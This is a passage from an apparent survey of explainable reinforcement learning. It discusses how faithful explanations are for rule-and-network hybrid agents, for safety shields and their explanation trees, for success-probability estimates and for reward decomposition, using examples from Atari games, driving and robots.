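A further limit is that the tree stays readable even after the agent has stopped following it and relies on its Q-values. The driving rules concern only collisions, but the car is also rewarded for speed, so once trained it may learn to stay close to an obstacle that rule 1 would have steered it away from. When the Q-values and the tree agree, someone who cites the rule gives a plausible explanation of an action that the rule didn't produce.

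### Mixing rules with a neural network

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, keep the rules in use permanently. Their agents play Atari games with two policies side by side. A neural network receives the pixels on the screen, while a logic policy receives a list of objects with their positions and applies weighted rules to it. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a captive joey while monkeys attack and throw coconuts. One rule there is to go right if the player is to the left of a ladder on the same floor. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training adjusted their weights. The agent draws each action from a mixture of the two policies:

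π(a) = β π_neural(a) + (1 − β) π_logic(a)

The weight β, between 0 and 1, is the network's share and changes with the state. In the readable version of the system, a second set of rules determines β. For Kangaroo, these rules favour the network when a monkey (weight 0.78) or a coconut (0.51) is nearby, and the logic policy when nothing is around (0.11).

An observer who knows β can tell how much control each policy had at that moment, and one who also knows the action probabilities can work out which policy an action probably came from. Drawing from this mixture is equivalent to choosing the network with probability β, or the logic policy otherwise, and letting the chosen policy pick the action. The probability that a given action came from the network is therefore β π_neural(a) / π(a). Suppose β is 0.6, and "up" has a probability of 0.1 under the network and 0.9 under the logic policy. The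 mixture gives "up" a probability of 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42, of which the logic policy supplied 86%. An observer who looked only at β would have credited the network, because it had the larger weight. Policy shaping multiplies the probabilities from its two sources, so the result can't be divided between them in this way.

In all three games that Shindo and colleagues tested, the mixture scored higher than both a standard neural agent and NUDGE, an earlier logic-based agent given the same action rules. On the scale below, 0 is the score for random play and 100 is a human player's score.

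| Game | Mixture | Network only | Rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 474 | 26 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 95 | 15 | −4 |
| Donkey Kong | 48 | 28 | 2 |

The researchers deliberately left some skills, including the kangaroo's ability to punch, out of the description they gave GPT-4o. No rule recommends punching, so any explanation of why the kangaroo punched has to come from the network.

The network also makes the explanations unreliable. Shindo and colleagues examined individual moments of play and found that the logic policy keeps producing tidy explanations while the network is in control, and that these can omit a monkey right next to the player. They also had a language model write plain-English explanations from the logic policy's facts and the action taken. For one move to the right, the explanation cites a ladder on the same floor. If the network had made that move to dodge a coconut,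 an explanation written from the same facts would still cite the ladder. A reader who also sees a β close to 1 has a reason to distrust the explanation. To explain the network's own contribution, the system can only highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the action, and these highlights are noisy.

### When a network also sets the mixture

In another version of BlendRL, a second neural network calculates β from the pixels. The observer can still see that β was 0.9 and work out which policy an action probably came from. With readable rules, the observer could also see that β was 0.9 because a monkey was close. The network outputs only the number, and it may have responded to the monkey or to some detail of the background that happened to accompany monkeys during training. Nobody can therefore explain why the rules controlled the agent at one moment and not the next, which is often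 what an observer most needs to know about a mixed agent.

Over ten training runs per game in these tests, agents with readable mixing rules earned about twice the average return of agents with a less readable mixing network (186 against 92 in Kangaroo and 40 against 18 in Seaquest). They also kept using both policies, whereas the mixing network tended to favour one. Readable mixing requires a person or a language model to state in advance when quick reactions should take over from rules. *GRAIL* (2026), which builds on BlendRL, suggests that a mixing network may be the better choice where that knowledge is missing.

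Some agents use rules to narrow the options and a learned component to pick among them. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks for separate skills in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, rescues divers, shoots enemies and surfaces for oxygen. In the fully readable version, rules alone choose the skill. The submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close or there is no diver to rescue, and goes for a diver if neither is true.

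In the mixed version, several skills can qualify at once, and the agent chooses between them using learned Q-values. In one example, both fighting and rescuing qualified, and the submarine fought. The researchers write that this was "likely" because the diver was near the enemy. Even with access to the full system, they could say which skills the rules had allowed but had to guess why the agent chose that one. The two versions scored about equally well, and Emunds and colleagues recommend the fully readable one when interpretability is the priority.

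### Rule sets that outgrow their readers

A policy made of rules may be hard to read even if each rule is easy to read. NUDGE uses rules to choose every move. For Seaquest it needed 16 rules with 46 conditions, and an average decision took more than 23 checks. Emunds and colleagues used rules only to choose the skill, which reduced this to four rules, four conditions and three checks, few enough for a person to keep in mind.

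The comparison favors the smaller set because the count leaves out the neural networks that carry out the skills, and much of the complexity has moved into those networks. An observer can learn why the submarine was in fighting mode and can read the reward function that trained the fighting skill, but can't learn why it fired at that instant. Emunds and colleagues say explicitly that their claims don't cover how each skill works. They inferred readability from the counts and left a study with people for later.

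### Whether the words match what the agent perceives

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a rule from a game with keys and doors: pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door. Anyone can check this rule at a glance, but not whether the program has correctly recognized the key, the door and the colours. Many studies assume that it has. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes a function that translates states into symbols, and Emunds and colleagues gave their agents lists of objects directly, though they also ran a test with noisy detections.

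Shindo and colleagues tested failed recognition by hiding each detected object from trained agents with a probability between 10% and 50%, and performance dropped considerably. An agent that can't detect a monkey may give control to the logic policy when it most needs the network. The explanation "the rules took over because nothing was around" would then be faithful to how the agent used its input but wrong about the game, because a monkey was nearby.

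The definition of a word in a rule can also be wrong. GPT-4o wrote the short functions that turn positions into terms such as "left of" and "close by". In the version Shindo and colleagues published, the function for "close by" returns higher values for objects that are farther away. The published version may be simplified, since the trained agents did rely on the network when enemies were near. But a reader who sees only the rule "use the network if a monkey is close by" cannot notice the problem.

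### Advice programs written by language models

A language model can write its advice once, as a program that people can inspect, instead of suggesting or rewarding individual actions. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write programs in RLang, a language for describing knowledge about a task to reinforcement learning agents. The tasks are grid puzzles in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it and must find a key, unlock a door or fetch a box.

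The program for the unlocking task is a list of rules in order of priority. The agent moves through an open door directly ahead, tries to open a closed or locked door directly ahead, or picks up a key directly ahead. If none of these rules applies, it goes towards a visible key, or towards a visible door if it sees no key, and otherwise explores along the walls. Kadkol and Wong ran each program, watched what it did, and described any failures to the language model so that it could try again. The simplest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six, so part of the advice came from the researchers.

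People can check a program like this by reading it, which they can't do with network weights. In the condensed version that Kadkol and Wong print, the agent already has the key when it approaches the door, according to a comment beside that step, but the code checks only whether a door is visible. The step for opening a locked door doesn't check for the key either. An agent following the printed code would keep trying to open the door indefinitely if it reached the door before seeing the key. A careful reader can find this problem in a few minutes, but a reader who trusted the comment would have the wrong explanation for why the agent was stuck.

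Longer programs are harder to diagnose. Some longer programs written for the agent's limited view made it walk in circles or alternate between two moves. Kadkol and Wong found the causes hard to isolate because many rules interacted.

The program's share of the decisions also shrinks during training. At the start, the agent follows the program on a quarter of steps, acts at random on another quarter, and uses its own Q-values on the remaining half. The first two shares fall to 2.5% each during the first fifth of training. To test how much the quality of the advice matters, the researchers took a working program with eight parts, such as finding the key and finding the box, and replaced one or two of them with random moves. With the box-finding part disabled, the program alone earned an average return of about 0.2. The agent that trained with it learned slowly but ended near 0.9, a level that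 agents trained with less badly damaged programs reached much earlier. An agent with no advice stayed near zero throughout.

The trained agent finds boxes well, even though the program it learned from contains no instructions for finding them. This is a success for the training method, but it means that reading the program can help explain only how the agent got started, not how it now searches for a box.

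### Rules taken from the policy itself

If the learned policy makes most of the decisions, another option is to express that policy as rules. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, replace the table of Q-values with a sum of weighted rules for each action:

Q(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ equals 1 if the rule's condition holds in state s and 0 if it doesn't, and training finds both the conditions and the weights. The agent chooses its actions using the same rules that explain them, so the explanation always matches how the agent chose the action. The mountain-car agent printed in the paper has 18 rules. One of them subtracts 28.2 from the value of accelerating right whenever the car isn't already moving right. Another adds 5.6 to the value of doing nothing when the car is in the left part of the track and rolling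 right at speed.

With at most ten rules per action, these agents matched standard methods in most of seven small environments. In the mountain car they averaged −147.7, against −149.0 for an ordinary Q-table. In Taxi, which involves picking up passengers and planning routes, they averaged −21.5 against 10.6. The researchers attribute this to the fixed number of rules, which was too small for the task. Adding rules makes the list harder to read and may not improve performance. In the mountain car, agents with ten rules per action earned more reward than agents with 50, although those with 50 reached the hilltop most often.

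Even when an action's value is the sum of only a few rules, reading one rule alone can mislead. In blackjack, one rule subtracts 0.538 from the value of stopping when the dealer shows 9 or more and the player has 20 or less. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a player with 20, including an ace, might do better to draw another card. But the same hand also triggers a rule that adds 0.349 to the value of stopping, and the choice depends on the totals for both actions.

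Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, 2025) leave the trained network in place and look for rules that describe parts of its behaviour. They record 600 episodes, estimate which features of the state affected the agent's choices, and search for conditions that predict when it takes or avoids an action. They keep a rule only if it is at least 90% accurate on recorded behaviour and applies at least 1% of the time. A typical rule from Pac-Man is that the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) also extracts rules from a trained policy, and needs far fewer because it accepts any of several almost equally good actions in a state.

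Extracted rules describe the network, which still chooses the actions. A rule with 90% accuracy is wrong in about one case in ten. Even when a rule matches the network's action, it may give the wrong reason. For example, the rule may attribute an avoided move to a wall when the network was responding to a ghost on the same side.

Tappler and colleagues also use the rules to find gaps in what the agent has learned. A person supplies a fact about the game, such as that rotating the maze by 90 degrees changes nothing important. The program then derives matching rules for east, south and west from the rule about walls to the north, and enforces them while the agent plays. If the score rises significantly, the agent had not applied what it learned about one direction to the others. In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the rule groups exposed such a weakness, compared with 4% or less for randomly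 generated rules. In three of the five driving environments, however, the random rules exposed more.

Enforcing the best groups together raised the average score in the full-sized Pac-Man level from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the network for twice as long didn't improve the score. In one highway-driving task, enforcement raised the average reward from 48 to 194. When an enforced rule forces an action against the network's preference, the rule is an override, and citing it faithfully explains what the agent did. A rule that only forbids an action works like a preemptive shield, so it explains only part of the choice.

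## Explaining why a safety rule blocked an action

When safety is at stake, people may most need to know why an agent could not take an action. A passenger may not care why a car keeps to the left lane, but will want to know why it could not maintain its speed. Some researchers therefore explain the safety constraint first and leave the learned policy opaque.

The constraint is usually a shield. Its specification may be a readable sentence, but the shield is typically a large table of the actions allowed in each state. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the table doesn't include reasons for its entries. Someone who asks why an action was blocked therefore has to make sense of both an opaque table and an opaque neural network. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, likewise calls the shield "a sort of black box"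 from the user's perspective.

### The risk of each action

The method starts from a safety specification and a world model, which lists the states, the actions and the probability of each outcome. Standard software then computes two kinds of risk. The risk of a state is the lowest achievable probability of breaking the specification within the next h steps, which is the probability if the agent always takes the safest action. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

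risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. An action counts as safe if its risk is at most ε, a threshold the user sets. Comparing each action's risk with ε sorts the states into four classes.

| Class of state | Condition | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the threshold | Every action |
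| Critical | Some actions are within it and some above | The actions within it |
| Dangerous | Every action is above it, but nothing has gone wrong yet | The least risky action |
| Unsafe | The specification is already broken | Nothing |

### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues explain a shield with several decision trees, each of which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A single tree could replace the whole table, but it may be too large to read because a shield can allow any combination of actions. The first tree, which they compute in advance, places each state in one of the four classes. If the state is critical or dangerous, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows there and in similar states. If the user asks about one blocked action, a third tree shows what could happen if the agent took it.

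In one example, a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7, and the shield does not let the car keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the gap is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is safe, because the gap is under 5 metres. The third shows that the car would reach position 5 at its current speed, and from there even braking would not prevent a collision within the next two steps.

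The first tree classifies every state exactly as the risk calculation does, so it is faithful to the shield. Rules extracted from a trained network, by contrast, only approximate the network.

### A blocked move on a frozen lake

Rieder and colleagues also tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid of slippery tiles without falling into a hole. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise slips in another. The threshold is 0.075, with no limit on the number of steps.

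At position (6, 7), the shield blocks a move north. To show why, the program assumes that the agent goes north and then always takes the safest available action. It collects the paths that end in a hole, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds the threshold of 0.075. Here they add up to 0.08, so the move is too risky. The risk is at least 0.08, because the program stops collecting paths once they pass the threshold. Other actions after the move could not lower the risk, so the explanation holds whatever the policy would have done next.

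The tree doesn't include the reason for the 0.075 figure, which a person chose. A reader could also mistake this figure for a limit on the agent's overall chance of falling in. The calculation assumes that the agent will take the safest actions after the current one, but the agent may take another permitted risk on its next move. If ten moves in a row each carried a 7% chance of an immediate fall, the agent would fall into a hole about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52).

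Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe the same problem in a related kind of shield that also judges each step separately. They prove that no shield can both cap the overall probability of harm and leave unchanged every policy that stays within the cap. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two places, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the cap is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one place stays within the cap, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. Because the shield has to work for any policy and observes only the place the agent has reached, it must block at least one of the fatal actions, even for an agent that would have acted safely in the other place. A faithful explanation of that block would have to mention what some other agent might have done in the place this one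 never reached.

### How much smaller the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree, counting both questions and end points. They applied the method to a highway task, in which a car must keep 20 metres from other vehicles, and to two models of an aircraft that must stay near the centreline while taxiing. The threshold was zero in both tasks.

| Task | Table entries | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Nodes in the second tree (average) |
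|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first model | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second model | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

In the largest case, a single tree reduces the table's 232,216 entries to 555 nodes, and layering reduces these to about 102. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the two layers, just under 70 and 36. Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. In three of the six cases, the two layers together have slightly more nodes than the single tree, for example 38 against 37 in the second taxiing model. Some trees are also much larger than the averages. With two lanes and variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes.

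Node counts may overstate the benefit of layering to someone who asks about a single state, because that person follows only one path through each tree. If the trees in the largest case were perfectly balanced, the single tree would require at most nine questions and the two layered trees at most ten. Real trees are rarely balanced, so layering may still shorten the path, but node counts don't measure path length.

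The size of a tree also depends on which quantities its tests can use. The highway trees use hand-written ones, such as the distance left before the car breaks the safety requirement if it accelerates. Rieder and colleagues write that adding one more, for a few special lane changes, would shrink the largest tree drastically but require more knowledge of the task. Cano Córdoba suggests simplifying the shield itself instead, and accepting that it may block more than it has to. In the earlier example, a rule to brake whenever the gap is under 10 metres would be easy to explain, but it would also forbid the car to hold its speed at 7 metres, where that is safe.

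Smaller trees may not be easier for people to understand. Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work, although *xSRL* (2024) had already tested other safety explanations on people. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which also counts nodes, acknowledges that only user studies can validate this measure. Earlier evidence is mixed. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), one study found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and their interpretability, but in another, medical experts rejected rules for being too short.

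Rieder and colleagues are also considering using generative AI to word the explanations for non-specialists. Gross and Spieker (2026) tested how well language models understand such environments in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. They asked three models questions such as which action is best or which of two states is safer, and graded the answers against exact calculations. The best model passed 85% of the test cases, a mid-size one passed 70%, and the smallest did worse than random guessing. They deliberately chose hard cases, and rewording a finished tree should be easier than working out the answer, but users would still need access to the tree to check the wording.

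### When the world model is wrong

The shield calculates risks using the world model, so every explanation based on those risks also depends on that model. With three lanes and variable speed, the threshold of zero should have ruled out every crash, but the car still crashed a few times during shielded training because the model did not match the simulator exactly. Just before such a crash, the trees could have classified an action as safe, accurately reflecting the shield's calculation even though the action was unsafe in the simulator.

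Engineers who have no model of the environment can let the system learn one. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes a shield that uses a learned model to predict what will happen. After the shield overrides an action, engineers can reconstruct the predicted unsafe paths that triggered the override, much as the third tree shows the paths into a hole. But the shield's safety depends on the model's accuracy, and the agent normally has to enter unsafe states during training to learn which states are unsafe.

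### The choice among allowed actions

When the shield allows only braking, it fully explains why the car brakes. When it blocks one move on the frozen lake and allows several others, it explains why the agent did not go north but not why it chose the direction it took. In a safe state the shield allows every action, so the choice depends entirely on the policy. Rieder and colleagues accept this limit because they set out to explain why actions are risky rather than why the policy prefers one action to another. They argue that keeping the learned policy preserves its performance.

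### Agents that trained behind a shield

A shield can also be the main reason an agent behaves safely when its policy seems to have learned caution. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of this in a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. Whenever the agent's snake approaches a crossing, the shield calculates the risk of a collision in each corridor ahead and blocks those that are too dangerous.

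The researchers trained one agent with a shield and one without. They trained two more with "informed" shields, one strict and one lenient, which also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
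| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

The four agents did about equally well with the shield on, and none lost through a collision. With the shield off, the agent from ordinary shielded training won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. In periodic tests during training, the shielded agents also collided more often once the researchers switched the shield off. A second set of agents, with rewards that favoured eating apples over attacking, showed the same general pattern, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain it.

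An agent without a shield crashes, loses points and learns to avoid the actions that led there. A shielded agent never has that experience, so its policy may rate an unsafe action as highly as a safe one. The penalties from the informed shields only partly solved this problem. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because the penalty applies to an action that might lead to a crash later, rather than to the action that directly causes it.

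When two of these agents play with the shield on, both may make the same careful turn. The explanation "It turned because it had learned that the other corridor leads to a crash" could be faithful for the agent that trained alone but false for the one that trained with a shield, whose policy might have chosen the other corridor. If so, the shield caused the safe turn, and studying the policy's Q-values would not reveal that.

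Researchers disagree about whether the shield can be removed after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows it to be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. The Snake results are evidence against doing this in general, because a policy that is optimal while unsafe actions are blocked may not be safe once they are available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also reports that agents rely too heavily on a shield that is suddenly removed. It proposes gradually applying the shield less often, so that the agent experiences the bad outcomes while it is still learning.

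Others keep the shield, or safety filter, in place permanently. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that dependence on the filter is then not a problem, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering during training need not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. Such a robot's action log might contain few overrides even though the filter influenced most of its tactics.

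### When no shield can be built

In a dangerous state, the shield used by Rieder and colleagues chooses the least risky action. A shield that has to guarantee safety cannot do this, and for some specifications no such shield exists. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) explain these cases by finding a short series of events that would make any shield fail.

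In their first example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the system answers with a whole number y. The specification requires that if x is below 2, y must be above 1 at the next step, and if x is 2 or more, y must be below x at the same step. If the environment picks 1 and then 2, y must be above 1 and below 2 at the second step, which is impossible for a whole number.

This explanation is unconditional, because the same two picks work whatever the system does. In a conditional explanation, the environment's later moves depend on the system's earlier ones. Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate both with a drone that must avoid obstacles in the wind. In the unconditional explanation, the wind is so strong that it pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In the conditional one, the drone recovers from a first gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite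 direction then causes a collision. Engineers learn from the first explanation that they have assumed too much wind, and from the second that their specification unrealistically lets the wind change direction from one step to the next.

Conditional explanations cover more cases but take much longer to find. With the faster of two search methods and a limit of ten steps, the unconditional search took at most 0.03 seconds on each test problem, after a few seconds of preparation, while the conditional search took at least 341 seconds. However, the unconditional search can find nothing even when a shield is impossible, because the environment may be able to win only by reacting to what the system does.

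## Explaining an action by what the agent expects from it

When a shield allows several actions, the learned policy chooses among them. One way to explain that choice is to state what the agent expects it to achieve. A passenger who asks why the car changed lanes probably wants an answer about the journey, such as "It expects to arrive four minutes sooner that way", rather than about the contents of a table or network.

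*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) bases this view on psychology. People usually explain someone's behaviour by referring to intentions, goals, motives or a passing state of mind, and the paper argues that agents should explain themselves in the same way. This is difficult for an agent with no model of its environment, which learns something closer to a habit than a goal. Its Q-values predict how much reward will follow an action, but not the events that would produce the reward.

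Explaining an action by its expected result is also harder when rules or advice help guide the agent. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes a definition of an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". On this definition, an expected result explains an action only if the agent acted because of it. A shield can override the action that the agent's expectations favour, and an adviser's bonus can change those expectations.

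### A chance of success in place of a Q-value

Few people would understand why a robot turned left if it cited a Q-value of −0.181. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the Q-value in explanations with the probability that the robot will complete its task. The paper proposes three ways to estimate this probability and compares them in a small simulation. A robot starts in one of six rooms and has to reach a table in another, by either of two routes. In each room it can go through the left door, go through the right door or stay. The four rooms along the way also have an exit from the floor, and taking it ends the attempt in failure. The robot earns 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the floor.

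The simplest estimate is a count. The robot lists the state and action at every step of an episode, and at the end adds them to a running total. If the episode succeeded, it also adds them to a total of successes. The estimate is then

chance(s, a) = times a was taken in s during successful episodes / times a was taken in s

After 50 episodes, the robot's chance of finishing the task from the first room, estimated from the counts, was 48% for going left, 70% for going right and 64% for staying. The robot could then explain its choice by saying, "I went right because that gave me the best chance of finishing the task."

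Alternatively, the robot can learn the chance of success in a second table, alongside its Q-values. After each step it corrects one entry:

chance(s, a) ← chance(s, a) + α [ f + chance(s′, a′) − chance(s, a) ]

The flag f is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the robot takes next. The update has no discount factor, so a success counts fully however many steps away it is. With the researchers' learning rate of 0.3, the first arrival at the table raises the entry for the robot's last move from 0 to 0.3, and the second raises it to 0.51.

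The remaining estimate needs no extra table, because it converts the Q-value itself. If the only reward is R, on completion, and the robot is n steps away from it, the Q-value is roughly Rγⁿ. Cruz and colleagues solve this for n and rescale the result:

chance ≈ (1 − σ) × [ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1 ]

They set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The term σ is the probability that the robot's movements don't go as intended.

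### How closely the estimates agree

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 robots for 300 episodes, once with reliable movements and once with a σ of 0.1. They measured how far the other estimates were from the count during training. For comparison, they also added 20% random noise to the count. The table shows their mean squared errors converted to typical differences in percentage points, with a range across the three actions.

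| Movements | Learned table | Converted Q-value | Count with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 10–13 | 8–10 | 14–16 |
| Unreliable | 12–13 | 7–8 | 13–16 |

The estimates rose and fell together during training, and Cruz and colleagues conclude that either of the two that need fewer computing resources can replace the count. The estimates agree less closely on the actual percentages. For one action with unreliable movements, the learned table was slightly further from the count than the noisy copy was. A typical difference of 10 points is also larger than the 6-point gap between going right and staying after 50 episodes. The count is itself an imperfect standard, since it includes all the failures from early training, when the robot had learned little about the building.

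The methods differ more clearly in how much memory they need. The learned table doubles the agent's memory, which for the mountain car would mean another 1,200 numbers. The conversion needs almost no extra memory. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the memory for counting grows with the number of states, actions, steps and episodes, and they rule it out for large tasks. But their published procedure clears the list at the start of each episode, so it would need only two tables of totals and one episode's list. Neither kind of table works by itself when the state is a camera image, although a second neural network could replace the learned table.

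The conversion takes little computation because it only rescales the distance to the goal and calls the result a probability. With γ = 0.9, each further step to the goal lowers the result by about 2.3 percentage points. For a robot at the start of a 20-step corridor, the formula would give a 54% chance of success even if nothing could go wrong. Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm's scale so that the curve would resemble the other two estimates in their six rooms, and it may not fit other tasks. In the mountain car, where every reward is −1, a Q-value of −6 would give a result above 1, which the formula caps at 100%.

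They also applied the conversion to a simulated robot arm that sorts six objects using camera images. The arm could explain that it grabbed an object because this gave a 59% chance of sorting everything, compared with 38% for moving left. Counting was not feasible in this task, so they could not check the 59% against a counted success rate.

An accurate success probability can also fail to explain a choice. A trained mountain-car agent will nearly always reach the hilltop whatever it does on the next step, so all three actions have almost the same chance of success. The agent prefers one of them because that action gets it there sooner, so "I backed up because it had the best chance of success" would be a poor explanation.

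### What an adviser does to the estimates

Cruz and colleagues tested robots that learned without an adviser or a shield, so the effect of outside help has to be worked out from the formulas. Ordinary reward shaping distorts the converted Q-value most directly. If completing a task earns 10, and two actions have Q-values of 5 and 6 from the task alone, the conversion gives them an 85% and an 89% chance of success. If an adviser's bonus of 2 raises the first Q-value to 7, its chance becomes 92%. The agent then takes the first action and reports that this action had the best chance of success, although the bonus did not make it more likely to succeed.

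Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of the actions but changes their reported chances of success. A potential of 2 lowers the Q-value of 6 to 4, which lowers the reported chance from 89% to 80% unless someone adds the potential back before calculating it.

The learned table avoids this distortion because f depends only on whether the robot completed the task. Cruz and colleagues mention this as an advantage, since the reward can then include shaping terms that a non-expert would find hard to interpret. Advice still changes what the robot does, and so how often it succeeds, but the table should reflect that. In the example above, a well-trained table could show that the robot had chosen the action with the lower chance of success. The listener would at least know that something besides success had determined the choice.

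Counting has a different weakness, which is that the totals combine attempts made with and without help. Suppose a robot takes an action 60 times while an adviser guides its later steps and succeeds 54 times, then takes it 40 times alone and succeeds 20 times. The count gives a 74% chance of success, but the unaided robot succeeds only half the time. The learned table gradually replaces old experience with new, so it would move towards 50% after the adviser left.

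### Splitting the reward into named parts

A chance of success reduces everything the agent expects to one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), instead divide the reward into parts with names that people understand, such as fuel, collisions and progress, and give each part c its own Q-value. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. After each step it corrects every part:

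Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here r_c is the reward of that type, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the next state. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the values are stored in tables and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each part converges to its true value under the best policy.

Every part must use the same a⁺. In an earlier method, each part's value was calculated as if the agent would next take the action that was best for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this method in a grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. One agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The treasure part predicted that the agent would take the treasure next, while the gold part predicted that it would go for gold. Walking into the wall left both outcomes possible, so it had the highest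 total value, and the agent collected neither the treasure nor the gold.

To explain a choice, the method subtracts each part of the rejected action's expected value from the same part of the chosen action's. The differences can be shown as a bar chart. *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested such charts on non-experts. If there are many bars, a minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and then the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why each of those advantages was necessary.

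### The adviser's bonus as a part of its own

The same subtraction can show whether the task or an adviser determined a choice. Suppose a car behind a slow lorry can stay there or overtake. An instructor has often rewarded it for staying behind, and the designer stores this reward separately.

| Part | Stay behind | Overtake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Collisions | −1 | −3 | +2 |
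| Fuel | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Instructor | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The car stays behind, at a disadvantage of 4 points for speed. The instructor's 3 points and the 2 for collisions are enough to outweigh this, so the minimal explanation leaves out fuel. In words, the car stayed behind despite the loss of speed because the instructor had approved of it and a collision was less likely. Without the instructor's points, overtaking would lead by 4 to 3. The listener can see that the instructor's approval changed the decision, which would not be clear from the totals of 6 and 4 alone.

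The parts correctly divide what the agent expects if it keeps following its present policy. Because the bonus helped to form that policy, they don't show what the car would have done if the instructor had never been there. For example, an action might lead to the state where a bonus of 2 turned task values of 5 and 6 into totals of 7 and 6. With γ = 0.9, that action has a task part of 4.5 and an adviser part of 1.8. Removing the adviser part leaves 4.5, but an agent trained without the adviser would have learned 5.4, because it would have chosen the action with the task value of 6 next.

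Juozapaitis and colleagues provide some evidence that separating an agent's expected reward into parts can reveal the influence of outside help. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, they kept four shaping rewards separate from the rewards for landing, crashing and burning fuel. A safe landing earned 100 points and a crash lost 100. To their surprise, the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's choices. Even near the landing pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most, the differences between the actions' expected rewards came mainly from the shaping rewards for speed and distance.

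They warn that an engineer should know this, because the aim is to maximize the game's own reward. The same bars may have a less worrying explanation. Each part is computed as if the agent acts well after the current step, and one bad step rarely makes a crash unavoidable. The crash part can therefore be almost equal for two actions even if the agent learned most of its caution from the crash penalty.

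Once the values have converged, potential-based reward shaping does not affect a comparison between actions in the same state, because it changes all their values by the same amount. It may still have determined how quickly the agent learned its preference.

### Recovering the parts later

The lorry example works only because the designer kept the instructor's reward separate during training. For agents that stored only totals, some methods try to recover the parts.

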